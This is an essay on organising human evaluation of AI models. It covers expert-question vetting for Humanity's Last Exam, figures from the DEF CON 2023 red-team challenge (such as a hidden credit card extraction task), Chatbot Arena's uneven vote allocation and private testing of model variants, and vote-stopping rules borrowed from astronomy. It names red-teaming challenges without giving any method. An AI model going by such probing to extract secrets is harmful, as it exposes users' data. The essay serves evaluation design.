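Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert knowledge organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It offered $500,000 in prizes, and everyone whose question was accepted became a co-author. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that people made more than 70,000 attempts and that about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read each of these one to three times. After a second round of review, the organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others private to detect cheating.

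The first round therefore took between 13,000 and 39,000 reviews, or 5 to 16 for every published question. If a review takes 15 minutes, that is 3,250 to 9,750 hours of work by people with graduate degrees. Without the automatic check, the reviewers could have faced five times as many questions. But the check also lets through any question whose official answer is wrong, because models appear to fail those questions too, so reviewers still had to look for mistakes. The organisers also asked the public to report errors after publication.

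Having experts write the questions reduces the number of bad questions but not the need for reviews. *FrontierScience* (2026) describes a science test with more than 500 Olympiad-style questions and more than 200 research questions. Every Olympiad question had at least one independent review and every research question had at least two, so there were more than 900 reviews before experts went over the whole collection again.

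Fault-finding creates a similar burden. In August 2023 leading AI companies let visitors to DEF CON, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas, look for faults in their models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public event of its kind. According to the organisers' figures in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models in two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these as successes, and graders accepted 2,702.

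| | Humanity's Last Exam | DEF CON test |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | over 70,000 | 17,469 |
| Sent to people to check | about 13,000 | 6,384 |
| Accepted | 2,500 published | 2,702 |
| Accepted, as a share of those checked | 19% | 42% |

Accepted submissions weren't necessarily useful. An accepted conversation met the terms of a challenge, but many may have shown the same weakness.

Participants also split unevenly across the 21 challenges. An even split would have given each challenge 832 conversations. The most popular challenge, about a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350, while false information about citizens' rights drew 275 and unequal treatment of majority and minority groups drew 191. The three most popular challenges took 31% of the conversations and the three least popular took 5%. As in the three-project example, people picked what appealed to them, and nobody directed them to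 the less popular challenges.

### Whose models got the votes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking of models that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of 2 million of these contests and estimated who had received the data:

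| Models | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 20.4% |
| Google's | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Part of the gap came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, while no model from the start-up Reka passed 3.3%. Companies could also enter unreleased versions under false names and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 such versions in the month before it released Llama 4. If each needed 1,000 votes, volunteers cast 27,000 votes to help Meta choose which one to release.

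Extra votes improve the estimate of a model's win rate most when the model has few votes. If a model wins half its contests, the margin of error on that figure is about 3.1 percentage points either way after 1,000 votes and 2.2 after 2,000. Going from 10,000 to 11,000 votes cuts it only from 0.98 to 0.93. Telling two models apart takes far more votes when they are nearly equal. If one beats the other 60% of the time, about 100 votes between them are enough, but at 51% it takes about 9,600. A good organiser would therefore send extra votes to new models and close pairs, whoever made the models. Chatbot Arena's researchers had once proposed something similar, and Singh and colleagues urged the site to return to it.

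LMArena disputed much of the criticism. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put open models' share at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%, which left out open-weight models. The two open categories in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agreed on the numbers and differed mainly over which models count as open. LMArena also said that any company could test as many unreleased versions as the site had room for, and that it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users. Favoring the best models is a reasonable way to keep volunteers coming back, but it serves a different aim from reducing uncertainty in the ranking.

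The rules have since become clearer. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), each public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", but new and leading models appear more often. The site lists the models it retires, waits for at least 1,000 votes before ranking a model, and corrects the scores for unequal exposure. This correction removes bias, but the score of a model that few people have judged still has a wide margin of error. Companies may still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them without publishing a score. At least 20% of contests must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

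### Stop asking once the answer is clear

Astronomers have worked on the same problem for longer. On the website Space Warps, volunteers search telescope images for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends light from objects behind them. Lenses are rare, so most images contain none, and extra looks at those images waste volunteers' time.

*Space Warps* (2015) introduced SWAP, a program that uses test images with known answers to estimate how often each volunteer spots a gravitational lens and how often they report one that isn't there. After every vote, it updates the probability that the image contains a lens, giving more weight to reliable volunteers. Once the probability is high or low enough, the site stops showing the image. In the first search, described in *Space Warps II. New Gravitational Lens Candidates from the CFHTLS* (2015), the organisers ran SWAP every night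 to remove settled images and add new ones. At the end, three experts had only 665 images to inspect.

*Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI. Crowdsourced lens finding* (2020) reports that it usually takes about 4 votes to settle an image without a lens and 11 to settle one with a lens. That search stopped showing an image when its probability of containing a lens fell below 1 in 100,000 after at least four votes, or once it had 30 votes. Because SWAP ran only once a day, some images kept collecting votes after they were settled.

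Galaxy Zoo 2, in which volunteers sorted galaxies by shape, had no such rule, and the typical galaxy received 44 votes. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (2018) applied SWAP to the votes on the project's first question and found that the project could have sorted its galaxies nearly five times as fast, with 95.7% of the labels matching the originals. If a program had sorted some of the galaxies as well, the work would have been at least eight times as fast, with 93.1% matching.

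Astronomers still use SWAP. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration* (2026) describes a search of images from the Euclid space telescope in which each image starts with a 1 in 2,000 probability of containing a lens. Volunteers then grade the promising images, each of which gets exactly ten votes.

### Two votes or ten?

The same method could sort AI models' answers into faulty and sound. Suppose 20% of the answers are faulty, and each evaluator flags 80% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 answers, one evaluator would flag 16 of the 20 faulty ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so a flagged answer has a 16 in 24 chance of being faulty, or 67%.

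Odds make it easier to account for later votes. The odds that an answer is faulty start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A "fault" vote multiplies them by 8, because it is eight times as likely on a faulty answer as on a sound one (80% against 10%). A "no fault" vote multiplies them by 20/90, or about 0.22.

| Votes so far | Chance that the answer is faulty |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One "fault" | 67% |
| Two "fault" | 94% |
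| Three "fault" | 99% |
| One of each | 31% |
| One "no fault" | 5% |
| Two "no fault" | 1% |

Many projects collect a fixed number of votes on everything. The comparison below is between a fixed ten votes per answer and two stopping rules, for 1,000 answers of which 200 are faulty. Both rules also stop at ten votes and then accept the more likely verdict.

| Rule | Votes needed | Faults missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 |
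|---|---|---|---|
| Ten votes on every answer | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop above 99% or below 1% | 3,900 | 3 | 2 |
| Stop above 95% or below 5% | 2,700 | 12 | 4 |

The 99% rule saves about 60% of the votes but makes two or three more mistakes per 1,000 answers. With 10,000 votes, organisers could check about 2,500 answers instead of 1,000. The 95% rule saves more votes but misses 12 faults, because it dismisses an answer after two "no fault" votes. Organisers looking for dangerous faults should set the lower limit well below 1%, while those estimating how often a model makes minor errors could accept the 95% rule.

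The starting figure also affects how many votes are needed. With evaluators this accurate, an image that starts at 1 in 2,000 needs four "lens" votes in a row to reach 67%, which an answer here reaches after one vote. If organisers assume that faults are common when they are rare, the method will mark sound answers as faulty too quickly.

### Matching evaluators to the work

If an answer has a 20% chance of being faulty, a single flag from an evaluator who catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags only 2% of sound answers raises that chance to 92%. A vote from someone who flags half of all answers, whether or not they are faulty, leaves it at 20%. At DEF CON, graders accepted 58 of the three prizewinners' 72 submissions (81%), compared with 42% of everyone else's. A project that keeps records of each evaluator's results can send its hardest items to the people most likely to judge them correctly.

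One overall score can mislead, however. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017) found that volunteers looking for exploding stars were very good at spotting bright ones and much worse at faint ones, a difference that the basic SWAP method ignores. An evaluator could be excellent on cooking advice and poor on drug doses. Separate scores for each subject would fix this, but each score needs its own test items, and most volunteers in the star search had submitted only a few classifications. Organisers may do better at first to ask people what they know. They can also train volunteers while measuring them. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). Refining the strong lens sample* (2026) describes showing volunteers training images early on, each followed by a message explaining what to look for.

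Reports of faults need sorting too, because many people find the same ones. Suppose 300 reports describe 60 different faults and each takes ten minutes to read, so that reading them all takes 50 hours. If volunteers first checked a list of known faults and added a tally mark to any they recognised, staff would read only 60 reports, which would take 10 hours, and the tallies would show which faults were common. The list can name the kind of fault without explaining how to produce it. A later DEF CON challenge used a version of this idea. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that participants had to find flaws that the model's documentation didn't already mention.

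Staff time limits how much volunteer work a project can use, so organisers should work out that limit before they invite anyone. If a hundred volunteers each write ten test questions and each question takes 15 minutes to check, the group needs 250 hours of checking. If its only reviewer has 40 hours, the organiser could first ask each volunteer for their single best question, which would take 25 hours to check. The 20 volunteers who wrote the best ones could then write three more each, which would fill the other 15 hours. A flat limit of one question each would be simpler, but it would leave the strongest contributors with nothing more to do.

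Specialists should see only the answers other evaluators can't settle. Under the 99% rule, about nine of the 1,000 answers would still be undecided after ten votes. A doctor or lawyer who needed 15 minutes for each could settle them in a little over two hours. When such cases build up, an organiser with a registry of specialists can call people from the right field in stages, as the blood service does, in case the first person is busy. The registry could also fill gaps in coverage. At DEF CON, the challenge on inconsistencies between languages drew only 414 conversations, and a list of people by language would have shown whom to ask.

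### When everyone misses the same fault

The vote arithmetic assumes that evaluators err independently, which is often false. Suppose a fifth of the faults are visible only to specialists. Ordinary evaluators flag these 10% of the time, the same rate at which they flag sound answers, but catch 97.5% of the other faults. They still catch 80% of faults overall, so their record looks the same as before. But after two "no fault" votes, the chance that the answer is faulty is 4.8%, not 1.2%, and after ten such votes it is still 4.8%. More votes from the same kind of evaluator don't help, yet a program that assumed independence would report a lower chance of a fault after each one.

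To check whether volunteers share a blind spot, organisers can send specialists a random sample of the answers that volunteers passed as sound. If the specialists find five faults in 100, the organisers know there is one and can send that subject to other evaluators. AI models can provide a second opinion, but a panel of models trained in similar ways may all miss the same faults. Hiding earlier votes also helps, because people who can see a running count may copy it.

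Volunteers also choose themselves. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that sites like Chatbot Arena measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers to typical questions, and not how well it performs on long tasks with real consequences. This is a strong objection to using votes to rank models by general quality. It matters much less for finding faults, because one person, however unusual, can show that a model gives dangerous advice. It does matter for estimating how often users meet a fault. The DEF CON organisers tried to widen the group by recruiting people from 18 states, including 220 community college students, but these recruits were still a small part of the crowd at a hackers' conference, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*.

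### Who profits from unpaid testing?

Arena raised its latest $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that 5 million people evaluate models on the site for free, while Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and academics to grade models' outputs, charges AI companies $60 to $200 an hour. Mercor's revenue passed $1 billion a year in 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported that the site had collected 50 million votes within months. At one minute each, those votes would be more than 800,000 hours of unpaid work.

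In return, the voters get free answers from leading models, often to questions they would have asked anyway, so the exchange seems fair for casual users. It seems less fair for experts who spend an evening checking chemistry questions. Humanity's Last Exam gave its contributors credit and offered prizes for the best 550 questions. The DEF CON test gave each of its three winners a graphics processor worth $4,500. If a company would otherwise have paid someone to do the same test, people who volunteer for the sake of AI safety mostly save the company money, much as a small gift to a well-funded research group can save Coefficient Giving money. Their time probably adds more at a nonprofit that can't hire testers but has someone to read the results.

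It is harder to keep evaluations independent of the laboratories. Arena's customers include the companies it ranks, and its investors include Andreessen Horowitz, a main funder of the super PAC network Leading the Future. Some of the people who wrote the main report on the DEF CON test worked for Cohere and Google, and the companies involved could read it before publication, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The writers said their analysis was independent. Critics can have interests too. Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in Arena's ranking.

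Open records partly solve this, because outsiders can check conclusions without trusting the people who drew them. Arena now publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data. Singh and colleagues used public records for much of their audit, but had to infer the private tests from contests they collected themselves. Organisers can also write their own questions, grade the answers themselves and test models that anyone can use. They need a company's permission to test a model it hasn't released.
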